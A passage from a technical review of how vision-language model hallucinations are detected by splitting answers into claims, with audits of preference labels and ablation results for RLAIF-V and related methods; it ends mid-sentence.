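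When the checker used the corrected facts instead of ChatGPT's, the correlation rose to 0.58. Part of this increase is automatic, since the grades came from the same corrected facts. But the increase also varied by checker, from 0.10 with LLaVA 1.5 to 0.04 with a version of BLIP-2 and less than 0.01 with OFA-EM, the least accurate of the three. A weak checker makes so many mistakes that a better list of claims barely helps. As checkers improve, mistakes in splitting answers probably account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

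### Errors that change the count

**Missed claims.** *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) shows a description of a pizza on a table that mentions a wine glass, cups, a fork, a knife, two bowls and a bottle. The list of six claims includes the glass and cups but omits the fork, knife, bowls and bottle. A model that had invented the bottle would not have been penalized for it.

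Splitting an answer can produce duplicate claims. FaithScore's splitter turned "The two suitcases in the image are black" into three facts, two of which were "There are two suitcases", once as an entity and once as a count. If the photograph showed only one suitcase, the answer would lose two points for one mistake. Repeated true claims don't change the number of rejected claims, but they lower the proportion rejected, which matters under the proportional rule. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites a similar finding from text fact-checking, where trivial claims inflated precision. Cho and colleagues found that only 65.4% of the questions from TIFA, an earlier method, were unique, compared with 97.5% of their own.

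Splitting a sentence into claims can make it unclear what a word refers to. One answer in the FaithScore paper describes a person on a motorcycle "while others are walking alongside the road". The extracted facts include "There are others" and "Others are walking." Without the rest of the sentence, "others" could refer to almost anything, so a checker will probably accept both claims whatever the picture shows.

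**Separating linked details.** Splitting "There is a red velvet couch" into "There is a red couch" and "There is a velvet couch" can hide an error. In a room with a red leather couch and a green velvet one, both claims are true, although there is no red velvet couch. Splitting can also turn a true statement into false ones. The prompt in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) tells the splitter to keep "white and black dog" as one claim, because neither "The dog is white" nor "The dog is black" is right.

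**Negation.** A splitter can lose the meaning of a negative statement while extracting a claim, and keeping negative words in the question afterwards, as RLAIF-V does, doesn't fix that. For example, it might split "The street is empty except for a cyclist" into "The street is empty", which is false, and "There is a cyclist". Similarly, a splitter that lists objects could extract "There is a hat" from "a man without a hat". The prompt in *VisExMEM* (2026) includes negation among the things claims must preserve, along with counts, spatial order and who does what to whom.

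One of the examples in FaithScore's own prompt adds a claim. The text mentions motorcyclists outside "a Polish gathering spot for women", but the example's list of facts includes a woman being in the spot, which isn't in the text.

**False presuppositions.** Cho and colleagues found that a checker may answer that there is no motorcycle in an image, then answer yes when asked whether the motorcycle is blue. *If We May De-Presuppose* describes the same problem in text, where questions that presuppose something make the verdicts inconsistent. In RLAIF-V, the checker answers each question separately, so an invented motorcycle might lower an answer's score by one point or two, depending on whether the checker accepts or rejects its colour.

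### Hedges, inferences and outside knowledge

Splitters differ in how they treat uncertain statements. Jing and colleagues give the example "a white bird, which is likely a swan". They class the bird as descriptive and the swan as analytical, so the swan is not checked. Atabuzzaman and colleagues instruct their splitter to remove the hedge, which would turn the same text into the claim "The bird is a swan."

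Rewriting hedged statements as plain claims suits a system that decides which claims to keep, as theirs does, because a plain claim is either true or false. In training, however, "This is a swan" and "This may be a swan" would receive the same penalty if the bird were a goose, so the policy model would have no reason to express doubt. If hedged statements were dropped instead, the model could avoid every penalty for a doubtful object by adding "likely", and its answers would become vaguer without becoming more accurate.

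A third option is to sort the parts of an answer by type and judge each type by a different standard. *Evian* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this to select training examples for vision-language models. A language model tags subjective inferences, such as a room feeling cosy, and statements that need outside knowledge, such as a lamp being in the Bauhaus style. The untagged text counts as visual description. A second model then scores the inferences for logic, the outside knowledge for accuracy and the description for its fit with the image. The Eiffel Tower's opening date, for example, would be scored as outside knowledge.

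The language model also rewrites or deletes the tagged parts to leave a purely visual text. In one of the paper's examples, "this is likely a wedding dress" becomes "a white dress". The rewriting model works from the text alone, so unless the answer had mentioned the colour elsewhere, "white" would be a guess from what wedding dresses usually look like, and such guesses can cause hallucinations in a splitter as they do in a captioning system.

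Jia and colleagues used the scores to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 300,000, most of which contained deliberate errors. A small model trained on the selection averaged 70.2 on six benchmarks, compared with 67.9 when they left out the splitting stage. This is only indirect support for separating the parts, because it measures the selected data and not the accuracy of the splits. They acknowledge that mistakes in splitting can carry over into the later scores.

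### Whether splitting helps the checker

Splitting an answer into claims, however accurately, is of little use if checkers judge whole sentences just as well. Research on text fact-checking gives reason to doubt that splitting helps. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some studies report gains and others losses. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* cites evidence that weaker checkers gain more than stronger ones, presumably because simple claims are easier for them to check.

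*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and the labels for the parts were reliable. Otherwise, it could make no difference or do harm. Leaving claims whole is also risky. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the system sometimes accepted a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

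Vethiappan and colleagues tested the question with images. Their task was to decide whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open, and the test set had 17,901 cases. They compared three main ways of presenting the sentence to a vision-language model:

- With the whole sentence, the best accuracy was 75.4%.
- With the facts listed together as parts of one statement, it was 75.7%.
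- With each fact judged separately and a fixed rule to combine the verdicts, the model got 468 cases right that it had got wrong with the whole sentence, but lost 644 that it had got right. That is a net loss of about one percentage point.

RLAIF-V also judges each claim separately, so this result is a reason for caution, but two differences make it less applicable. First, the test counted a sentence as supported only if every fact in it was. If a checker is right about each fact 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will be right about all the facts in a three-fact sentence only 73% of the time. RLAIF-V instead counts rejected claims, so one wrong verdict changes the total by only one. Second, the test's sentences were short, and nearly two-thirds contained a single fact, so splitting could do little to simplify them.

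Evidence from longer text is more favourable to splitting. When Yang and colleagues removed the splitting step from OmniHallu, its score on image descriptions (macro-F1, which weights true and false claims equally) fell from 83.0 to 75.0. The test is somewhat biased towards splitting, because the benchmark grades verdicts on individual claims and the reduced system had to judge the whole answer at once. Still, this 8-point drop was larger than the 5.3-point drop when they removed voting among several checkers.

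RLAIF-V's descriptions are long and its checkers were modest even by 2024 standards, so splitting probably helped more there than in the tests on single sentences. Showing the checker the whole answer next to each claim might restore the context that splitting removes, but it would also show the checker the wording that may have led the policy model to invent an object.

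## Audits of the labels: open models compared with GPT-4V and people

An accurate list of claims helps only if the checker's verdicts rank the better answer first. To test this, Yu and colleagues had people judge whether the preferred answer in preference pairs was at least as good as the other. They did the same for VLFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4V.

### How VLFeedback got its labels

*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) collected 82,400 instructions with about 67,000 images. At least four of twelve vision-language models, from small open ones to GPT-4V itself, answered each instruction. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four answers in one request. It scored each answer for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer fits the image) and ethical considerations, and gave reasons. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average score became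 the preferred answer.

Labelling cost about $0.004 per instruction, or roughly $330 for the whole dataset. At that price, Yu and colleagues' objection to the cost of GPT-4V is not very convincing, though their objection to copying a stronger model is better.

GPT-4V scored whole answers, which may have made its three scores less distinct. Scores for visual faithfulness had almost the same distribution as those for helpfulness, and Li and colleagues suspect that answers that seemed helpful also got higher marks for faithfulness. They warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers. It also gave its own answers an average of 4.60 out of 5 for visual faithfulness, while no other model averaged above 3.58. GPT-4V was probably the best of the twelve models, but its own ratings are poor evidence of how far ahead it was.

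The labels were still useful. Li and colleagues trained Silkie on them by applying DPO to Qwen-VL-Chat, an open 7B model. Training raised the model's MMHal-Bench score from 2.89 to 3.02, even though its answers grew from 22.3 to 27.3 words on average. They also trained a second model on pairs that always preferred GPT-4V's answer, whatever the ratings. On MME, a benchmark of short questions about images, that model's perception score fell from 1,439 to 1,210, while Silkie's rose to 1,540. So the ratings contained information beyond which answers GPT-4V had written.

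### How often people agree with the labels

Yu and colleagues report these levels of human agreement. The last two columns are calculations that assume a sample of 30 pairs.

| Source of the labels | Human agreement | As a count out of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking with the 34B checker | 96.7% | 29 | 83–99% |
| Claim checking with the 12B checker | 90.0% | 27 | 74–97% |
| Claim checking, scored by the proportion of rejected claims | 83.3% | 25 | 66–93% |
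| The 34B model scoring whole answers | 66.7% | 20 | 49–81% |
| VLFeedback (GPT-4V scoring whole answers) | 92.3% | no match | – |

The paper gives neither the number of pairs nor the number of annotators, but four of the five percentages match whole-number counts out of 30. A sample of 300 would fit all five, but then each figure would have had only about a one in ten chance of also matching a count out of 30, so four matches would be a big coincidence. The best guess is therefore about 30 pairs per source, with a slightly different number for VLFeedback, whose 92.3% could be 24 out of 26.

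If the sample was that small, only the comparison between claim checking and whole-answer scoring is solid. People disagreed with 1 pair from claim checking and 10 from whole-answer scoring, a gap that would occur less than 1% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Counting rejected claims led to 1 disagreement and taking their proportion led to 5, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in five. The lead over VLFeedback may rest on 1 disagreement against 2.

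Yu and colleagues also count ties as agreement, which raises all the figures. Suppose people see no difference between the answers in a share $t$ of the pairs. Labels assigned by coin toss would then reach an agreement of

$$t+\frac{1-t}{2}=\frac{1+t}{2}.$$

If a third of the pairs were ties, the coin would score 66.7%, the same as the 34B model scoring whole answers. It's hard to say how common ties were. In the separate test of the two benchmarks' judges, GPT-4 rated 34 of 100 pairs as ties on MMHal-Bench and 9 of 100 on RefoMB, but those answers came from different models, and answers from one model to one prompt are probably more alike. So the whole-answer labels may have been little better than guesses, and the real gap between good and bad labels is wider than the table suggests.

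The first version of the paper reported much lower figures, which it called "pairwise accuracy": 70.0% for counting rejected claims, 69.0% for averaging the checker's probabilities and 58.0% for the proportion. If this measure gave no credit for ties, and people saw no difference in about a quarter of the pairs, that would explain the rise from 70.0% to 96.7%. The two versions may also have used different pairs. Either way, 96.7% shouldn't be read as the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is actually better.

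### Did the open checker beat GPT-4V?

Li and colleagues ran their own test of GPT-4V's labels on 200 random pairs. People agreed with GPT-4V's preference 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. Yu and colleagues found 92.3% agreement for the same dataset. Ties could account for most of this difference as well.

If both lower figures exclude ties, GPT-4V's labels rank higher, at 76% against 70%. This shows how easily the order can change, but this ranking is no more reliable than the opposite one because the two studies used different pairs and different people.

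The pairs also differ in difficulty. VLFeedback's answers come from twelve models of very uneven quality, so the better answer in a pair is often obvious. RLAIF-V's pairs come from one model, so the answers are closer in quality and harder to rank, but they also produce more ties, which count as agreement. VLFeedback's labels are also partly based on helpfulness. If the people in Yu and colleagues' test were judging truthfulness, they would have marked some of those labels wrong for favoring the more helpful answer over the more truthful one.

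The comparison also changes both the model and the task, since GPT-4V scored whole answers while the open model checked single claims. Splitting the answers into claims made a large difference for the open model and might have helped GPT-4V too. A fair comparison would give both models the same claims.

GPT-4V was not an especially strong standard of comparison for this task. Yu and colleagues write that it often gets the existence and number of objects wrong, so they didn't use it as the judge for RefoMB. Their figures support the conclusion that an open model of 2024, checking one claim at a time, could produce labels about as good as GPT-4V's ratings of whole answers, but they don't establish that its labels were better. Matching GPT-4V would still be useful, since anyone can run the open model. Whether the trained model hallucinates less than GPT-4V is a separate question.

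### Why an imperfect checker can still rank answers

A model that hallucinates in half of its own answers can still produce good labels. The checker can misjudge some claims as long as it rejects more claims in the worse answer than in the better one.

Take two answers with ten claims each. Answer A has one false claim and answer B has three. Suppose that the checker rejects 80% of false claims and, by mistake, 5% of true ones. For an answer with $f$ false claims, the expected rejection count is

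$$\mathbb{E}[n_{\text{rej}}]=0.8f+0.05(10-f).$$

This gives averages of 1.25 for A and 2.75 for B, but the actual counts vary. If the checker's mistakes are independent, each count is the sum of two binomial variables, one for the false claims and one for the true ones. The chance of each outcome is then the total probability of the combinations that produce it. The table shows the results, along with two harder cases.

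| Case | Correct order | Tie | Wrong order | Correct among pairs that aren't tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false claim against 3 | 81.5% | 13.8% | 4.7% | 94.6% |
| 1 false claim against 2 | 60.6% | 26.9% | 12.4% | 83.0% |
| 1 against 3, but the checker always accepts two of the three | 25.9% | 41.7% | 32.4% | 44.4% |

In the first case, the checker gets all 20 verdicts right only 18% of the time, but it puts the answers in the right order 82% of the time. Tied answers don't form a pair, so about 95% of the remaining pairs have the correct label. When the answers differ by only one false claim, 17% of the labels are wrong. RLAIF-V draws pairs at random, so it includes many pairs this close.

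DPO can tolerate a fair number of random labeling errors. At the start of training, a mislabeled pair pushes the policy model in exactly the opposite direction from the same pair labeled correctly. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, the average push is $1-2\varepsilon$ times as strong as it would be with perfect labels. The push is 89% as strong in the first case and 66% in the second, so the model learns more slowly but still moves in the right direction.

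The rates of 80% and 5% are illustrative, and real checkers may do worse. The best result in the test by Vethiappan and colleagues was about 76%, though with three possible verdicts instead of two.

### When the checker and the policy model make the same mistakes

The third case in the table drops the assumption of independence. Suppose the policy model tends to mention a nonexistent silver fork when it describes pictures of food, and the checker makes the same error because it was trained on similar pictures. Two of B's three false claims are "There is a fork" and "The fork is silver", and the checker always accepts both. B's expected rejection count falls to $0.8+7\times0.05=1.15$, just below A's 1.25. Among the pairs that aren't tied, the worse answer now wins 56% of the time.

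Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because random mistakes cancel out over thousands of pairs but shared mistakes bias the labels in the same direction. When one answer mentions the fork and the other has an error that the checker can detect, the answer with the fork tends to be labelled as better, so training makes forks more common.

If every candidate answer mentions the fork, the labels are unaffected, but nothing in the data discourages the fork either.

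The checker's average accuracy may not reveal the problem. If invented cutlery made up a fifth of all false claims, a checker that missed only those claims would still catch 80% of the total. A small human audit can miss the problem too. If a shared mistake reversed the order in 5% of pairs, a sample of 30 would contain no such pairs about one time in five, and one or two such pairs would look like ordinary noise. A better audit would have people check the claims that appear often in the policy model's answers and that the checker nearly always accepts.

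Using several checkers is a partial remedy. FeedQuill, a method for making preference pairs described in *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), combines the verdicts of several open models on each claim. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but less so if they were all trained on the same captioned pictures.

### Ratings of whole captions

Ye and colleagues also tested claim-based scores in a different way. They had experienced annotators rate 500 detailed captions from different models, and then measured how well various automatic scores tracked the ratings. (The paper leaves the number of annotators as an unfilled "X".) RLAIF-V's score did much worse here than in the pair test:

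| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| FaithScore | 0.19 |
| RLAIF-V's score | 0.35 |
| METEOR, a word-overlap measure from 2005 | 0.36 |
| FLEUR, a score from a vision-language model | 0.42 |
| DCScore, Ye and colleagues' own measure | 0.66 |

On this test, counting rejected claims was no better than comparing a caption's words with those of a reference caption. FaithScore had done better in the study by Jing and colleagues, but the human grades in that study depended on the share of false claims, while the annotators here rated the quality of the caption.

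DCScore measures both accuracy and coverage. It needs a detailed reference caption, which human experts break into a set of claims $\mathcal{O}$. A language model splits the caption under test into a set $\mathcal{P}$ and finds the claims in it that the reference supports, $\mathcal{Q}$. GPT-4o then looks at the image and answers "yes" or "no" for each claim in $\mathcal{P}$, which gives the set of correct claims $\mathcal{P}_{\text{true}}$. The measure combines a precision and a recall:

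$$s_p=\frac{|\mathcal{P}_{\text{true}}|}{|\mathcal{P}|},\qquad s_r=\frac{|\mathcal{Q}|+|\mathcal{P}_{\text{true}}\setminus\mathcal{Q}|}{|\mathcal{O}|+|\mathcal{P}_{\text{true}}\setminus\mathcal{Q}|}$$

The set $\mathcal{P}_{\text{true}}\setminus\mathcal{Q}$ contains correct details that the reference omits. Adding them to both the numerator and the denominator of the recall gives the caption credit for them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of $s_p$ and $s_r$. DCScore is the average of two F1 scores, one for all claims and one for purely descriptive claims.

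RLAIF-V's score and F1 can rank the same two captions in opposite orders. Suppose the reference contains 20 claims and both captions make only descriptive claims. A short caption makes 5 claims, all true and all in the reference. A long caption makes 16, of which 10 are in the reference, 4 are true but missing from it, and 2 are false. With a perfect checker, RLAIF-V's score is 0 for the short caption and −2 for the long one, so it ranks the short one higher. The short caption has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/20, for an F1 of 0.40. The long one has a precision of 14/16 and a recall of 14/24, for an F1 of 0.70. Someone who wants a good description would probably choose the long caption, unless they want no false statements at all.

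This is the main reason agreement on pairs can be high while the correlation with caption ratings is low. People judge different things in the two tests, and the material also differs. The 500 captions came from different models, so they presumably varied more in length and detail than RLAIF-V's filtered pairs, and a score that ignores coverage matches people's ratings less well when captions vary in this way. A low correlation across such captions doesn't prove that the labels within RLAIF-V's own pairs are wrong.

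The comparison also favours DCScore, because Ye and colleagues designed both the measure and the test, and because DCScore uses GPT-4o and expert references while RLAIF-V's score uses no reference. But the references can't fully explain DCScore's better result, since it still correlated with the ratings at 0.55 when short COCO-style captions served as references. Ignoring statements that don't directly describe the image, as RLAIF-V does, lowered DCScore's correlation only from 0.66 to 0.62.

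Ye and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train LLaVA 1.5 7B with separate rewards for the proportion of correct claims and for the number of claims. The model's score on their DCScore benchmark rose only from 24.5 to 25.2 with the first reward alone, fell to 10.0 with the second alone because the model could make things up without penalty, and rose to 34.5 with both. The benchmark measures the same two qualities, which explains part of this gain, but results on LLaVA-Bench, an older test of general conversation about images, followed the same pattern. Labels based only on errors don't capture how detailed a description is, which also matters to people.

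### Whether the labels carry over to other data

In a less direct audit from the same study, Ye and colleagues trained one reward model on each of six existing preference datasets. They tested each model on held-out pairs from all six, where random guessing would score 50%.

The reward model trained on RLAIF-V's pairs predicted the preferred answer in 68.1% of new RLAIF-V pairs. Reward models trained and tested on other datasets scored higher, reaching 94.7% for RLHF-V, which uses human corrections, and 99.5% for POVID, which makes its worse answers by inserting errors. These higher scores aren't necessarily a good sign, because the two answers in those pairs have different origins, and a reward model may recognise human edits or inserted errors without using the image. RLAIF-V's same-condition sampling removes such clues, which makes the preferred answer harder to predict. Wrong labels could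 also explain some of the gap, and the test can't separate the two causes.

Results across datasets are more informative. A reward model trained on FeedQuill's pairs, which were labeled by different checkers under a different scoring rule, scored 69.4% on RLAIF-V's pairs, slightly more than the model trained on RLAIF-V's own data. The two sets of labels therefore have something in common that a model can learn, which could be the truth about the images or mistakes that open checkers share.

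The result on human data is less encouraging. On RLHF-V's pairs, where people had corrected the errors by hand, the reward model trained on RLAIF-V's labels scored 49.5%, no better than chance, while FeedQuill's scored 71.9%. Part of the reason may be that RLHF-V's answers come from older models that make different mistakes, but FeedQuill's reward model faced the same difficulty. So training on RLAIF-V's labels didn't give the reward model, at least at 7B, a general ability to tell a corrected description from a faulty one. This matters less for DPO, which trains the policy model directly on its own answers, than for anyone who wants a reusable judge.

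### A re-check of the HSA-DPO pairs

Newer models can also audit older labels. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) re-checked 8,386 published pairs from HSA-DPO, a method in which the preferred answer is a corrected rewrite of the other. Two small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, received the image and both answers, with instructions to approve a pair if the rewrite was clearly better grounded in the image and introduced no important new error.

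The judges rejected 568 pairs, or 6.8%. When Alqahtani and colleagues added one worked example of an approval and one of a rejection to the prompt, the judges rejected 1,254 pairs, or 15.0%, on the same images and answers. This lowered the approval rate by eight percentage points, nearly twice the gap between RLAIF-V's and VLFeedback's human agreement, so an AI judge's approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

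Both numbers probably understate how often the judges found problems. A pair passed if either model approved it, so pairs on which the two disagreed were not counted as rejected. The prompt also listed the hallucinations that HSA-DPO had found in the original answer, which may have biased the judges toward agreeing with HSA-DPO. GPT-4o mini received the images at low detail, so it could easily have missed small objects.

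Alqahtani and colleagues then had LLaVA 1.5 7B repair the rejected rewrites, and kept the repairs that GPT-4.1 mini approved. This left 8,062 pairs for training after the check without examples and 7,874 after the check with them. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the original pairs and on the checked ones:

| Training of LLaVA 1.5 7B | CHAIR$_s$ on Object HalBench | Hallucination rate on AMBER | Cover on AMBER |
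|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 35.9 | 51.7 |
| All pairs, ordinary DPO | 37.7 | 25.2 | 49.9 |
| All pairs, HSA-DPO's loss | 38.0 | 25.1 | 50.0 |
| Pairs from the check without examples | 36.0 | 25.5 | 49.6 |
| Pairs from the check with examples | 40.3 | 26.9 | 50.4 |

All four trained models hallucinated much less than the original and mentioned slightly less of what was in the images. On POPE's adversarial questions, F1 fell from 84.2 to 83.9 in the three trained models with valid results. The check had no clear benefit. The model with the stricter check did worst of the four on both hallucination measures, but each result comes from a single training run. The unrounded Object HalBench figures are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests they are based on 300 answers. The margin of error would then be five or six points either way, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst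 trained models.

The two models trained on checked pairs also used a different loss, which requires a larger gap between the two answers when the worse one has severe errors. With the paper's settings, this increases the gradient from a pair by at most 2.5% at the start of training, so the different loss probably had little effect on the comparison.

Removing pairs may not have helped because DPO was robust to the bad ones, as the calculation for random mistakes would predict, or because the judges removed the wrong ones. Having people check a sample of the 1,254 rejected pairs would help show which explanation is right, but Alqahtani and colleagues did no human audit.

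## Ablation experiments: what each part contributes, and whether a model can check itself

To test whether correct labels improve the model trained on them, Yu and colleagues ran ablation experiments, in which they changed one part of RLAIF-V and retrained LLaVA 1.5 7B. The table gives the answer-level rate on Object HalBench, which is the percentage of descriptions with at least one invented object. Before RLAIF-V training, the model's rate was 53.6%.

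| Part that changed | Variant | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | Both answers from LLaVA 1.5 | 10.1 |
| | Human-written preferred answers | 25.7 |
| | RLHF-V's human data | 28.5 |
| Source of the labels | 34B checker, claim by claim | 20.6 |
| | 12B checker, claim by claim | 33.0 |
| | VLFeedback (GPT-4V, whole answers) | 37.9 |
| | 34B model, whole answers | 53.1 |
| Scoring rule | Number of rejected claims | 13.3 |
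| | Average probability of "yes" | 15.3 |
| | Proportion of rejected claims | 27.1 |

Rates from different experiments can't be compared. The top row of each group is the same method (answers from LLaVA 1.5, the 34B checker, counting), but its rate is 10.1, 20.6 or 13.3 depending on the experiment. Only the experiment on answer sources used instructions from the RLHF-V dataset, and the amount of training probably differed too. The rates therefore don't show, for example, that scoring by proportion (27.1) does less harm than using the 12B checker (33.0). Some baselines also differ between the two versions of the paper. Untrained OmniLMM has a rate of 12.2 in the first version and 19.4 in the published one.

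Small gaps within an experiment may also be due to chance. If the benchmark has about 300 answers, as Alqahtani and colleagues' results suggest, a rate near 25% has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points. Counting therefore clearly beats the proportion, but not the average probability. The average probability did better on AMBER's yes/no questions, with 81.9% accuracy against 79.9% for counting. Counting did better on MHumanEval, where people found hallucinations in 61 of its 146 answers, compared with 73 for the average probability.

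### Why human-written answers did worse

In the variant with human-written answers, Yu and colleagues kept LLaVA 1.5's answers as the rejected ones but used RLHF-V's human corrections as the preferred ones. Although these corrections were more accurate than anything LLaVA 1.5 wrote, the hallucination rate rose from 10.1 to 25.7. Accuracy on AMBER's questions fell from 80.1% to 73.3%, about the same as before this training.

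They attribute this to style, the same concern that led them to sample both answers from one model. They add that the complete RLHF-V dataset may also have done poorly because none of its answers came from LLaVA 1.5, so its corrections may have dealt with mistakes that LLaVA 1.5 seldom makes.

Style was probably a bigger problem than mismatched mistakes. Using LLaVA 1.5's own answers as the rejected ones trained the model against its own mistakes, which should have helped a great deal if mismatch was the main problem. But the rate fell only from 28.5 to 25.7, which could be chance.

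Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, propose a different cause: DPO can hardly learn an answer that the model would almost never write. The strength of DPO's push on a pair is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big),$$

which is 0.5 at the start of training. Suppose the model gives a human-written answer a probability of $e^{-200}$, and the first updates raise it to $e^{-150}$. Then $h(y_w)$ is 50. With $\beta=0.1$ and the rejected answer unchanged, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.007. Training on this pair has almost stopped, although the model is still very unlikely to write the answer.

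Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the corrected answers first, so that it becomes likely to produce them, and then apply DPO. On LLaVA 1.5 13B, the same 4,800 examples worked much better with this step than without it. The corrections came from GPT-4V, so the method relies on a commercial model, which RLAIF-V was meant to avoid. But the result suggests that outside corrections can help if the model first learns to write in their style.

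Outside text can also contain details that the policy model can't see. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 7B on 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination doubled from 31.2% to 62.7%, but was 30.6% after fine-tuning on LLaVA's own descriptions. They conclude that the model learned to guess at small details. Longer answers may explain part of the increase, because the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%. Details the model can't see are probably less of a problem for RLHF-V, where people corrected the answers of weak models instead of writing detailed descriptions from scratch.

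### Reusing pairs and combining datasets

Yu and colleagues also trained four other models (LLaVA 1.5 7B and 13B, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2) on the pairs from OmniLMM's first round, which OmniLMM had both written and labelled. All four hallucinated less in descriptions and made fewer mistakes on AMBER's questions. Some improved more than OmniLMM itself, perhaps because they made more errors to begin with. Reusing pairs is useful in practice because collecting them takes most of the computing time.

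The result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of Yang and colleagues' argument, because LLaVA 1.5 learned from answers that another model wrote. It fits the style explanation well, since both answers in each pair came from OmniLMM and style gave no clue to the label, but it also fits the explanation about mismatched mistakes. OmniLMM's scores on the question types of MMHal-Bench correlate at 0.81 with LLaVA 1.5's, while those of Muffin and LLaVA 1.0 hardly correlate with them. A better test would change the style of the answers and keep the facts, as SENTINEL's developers did in a rewriting test of their later method, which is based on object detectors.

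Yu and colleagues also added HA-DPO's rule-generated pairs and RLHF-V's human corrections to RLAIF-V's data, and each addition reduced object hallucination further. The human corrections had done poorly alone but helped as a supplement, though a larger dataset might have helped regardless of its source.

### How much claim checking adds

The first version of the paper compares claim checking with whole-answer scoring for three checkers. LLaVA 1.5 7B is the policy model throughout.

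| Checker | Rate, whole answers | Rate, claim by claim | AMBER accuracy, whole answers | AMBER accuracy, claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 48.4 | 39.5 | 54.5 | 77.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 46.7 | 33.0 | 57.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 58.4 | 20.6 | 74.5 | 80.5 |

Checking claim by claim worked better than scoring whole answers for every checker. With whole-answer scoring, the largest checker produced the worst model on Object HalBench, and the published version's figure of 53.1 is still no real improvement on the untrained model. The two smaller checkers lowered accuracy on AMBER well below the untrained model's 73.5%. A larger checker improved descriptions only when it judged one claim at a time.

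However, the whole-answer prompt also used a different scoring scheme. It gave one point each for mentioning no absent objects, describing attributes and positions correctly, and describing relations correctly, plus up to three points for helpfulness. An answer with one invented object therefore lost the same point as an answer with five. Counting claims gives a finer scale and ignores helpfulness, so part of the gain may come from these differences. Asking the checker to count the errors in the whole answer would have been more informative.

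The comparison with VLFeedback, at 37.9, used the same amount of training data. But VLFeedback's answers came from twelve other models, and answers from other models had already done badly in the first experiment. The 17-point gap is therefore weak evidence about the quality of GPT-4V's labels.

### Can a model check itself?

When LLaVA 1.5 7B checked its own claims, the rate fell from 53.6 to 39.5. With the 34B checker, it fell to 20.6, so self-checking achieved about 43% of the larger checker's reduction. This comparison is a better test of self-checking than the OmniLMM setting, where no other checker labelled the same model's answers.

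The OmniLMM setting shows that a model can improve a lot without learning from a stronger one. OmniLMM's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell by 71% in the first version of the paper and 77% in the published one. Llama 3 split the answers into claims, but it never saw the images, so all the visual information in the labels came from OmniLMM. OmniLMM seems to be a better checker than LLaVA 1.5, since its labels also worked better on LLaVA 1.5's answers.

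Checking can be easier than writing. Suppose a model is right about 95% of individual claims and writes descriptions with twelve claims each. If its mistakes are independent, only about 54% of its descriptions will have no errors, because $0.95^{12}\approx0.54$. But to label a pair of answers correctly, the same model only has to find more errors in the worse one.

Chen and colleagues had LLaVA 1.5 7B describe 500 COCO images. For each object that CHAIR marked as invented, they asked the same model whether the object was in the image, and they deleted those for which it answered "no". This reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 14.3% to 9.3%.

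This supports self-checking, but also shows how much it misses. Let $\rho$ be the number of deleted objects as a fraction of all mentions. Then

$$\frac{0.143-\rho}{1-\rho}=0.093,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho\approx0.055.$$

The model rejected about 39% (0.055/0.143) of the objects it had invented and confirmed the other 61%. The test included no real objects, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored perfectly.

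A catch rate of 39% is much lower than the 80% used in the earlier ranking calculation. If everything else stays the same, an answer with one false claim beats an answer with three in 55% of cases, ties in 27%, and loses in 18%. About 76% of the resulting pairs have the correct label, compared with 95% before. That is enough to train on if the mistakes are random, but they probably aren't random when a model checks its own hallucinations.

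Self-checking did less well in other recent studies. In *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025), vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning gained less from using self-checks to choose among their answers than from taking a majority vote. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), a model located objects in a picture in several steps, and keeping the step it had verified as correct gave worse results than a single attempt. These studies tested whole answers and object positions rather than single claims, so they don't contradict the RLAIF-V results, but they give reason not to assume that self-checks work for every visual task.

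### What happens over several rounds

Yu and colleagues give little evidence on the effect of their own four rounds. The first version of the paper has a chart for OmniLMM that compares repeated rounds with ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Ordinary DPO soon stopped improving, while repeated rounds kept reducing object hallucination and raising the win rate against GPT-4V on RefoMB. The text gives no figures for the individual rounds, and the comparison is missing from the main text of the published version. The comparison also doesn't show that fresh answers caused the gain, because the looser limit on drift over several rounds may account for some of it.

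Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, give more detail. In their method, CSR, the policy model writes several candidate answers sentence by sentence, and each sentence $s$ receives the reward

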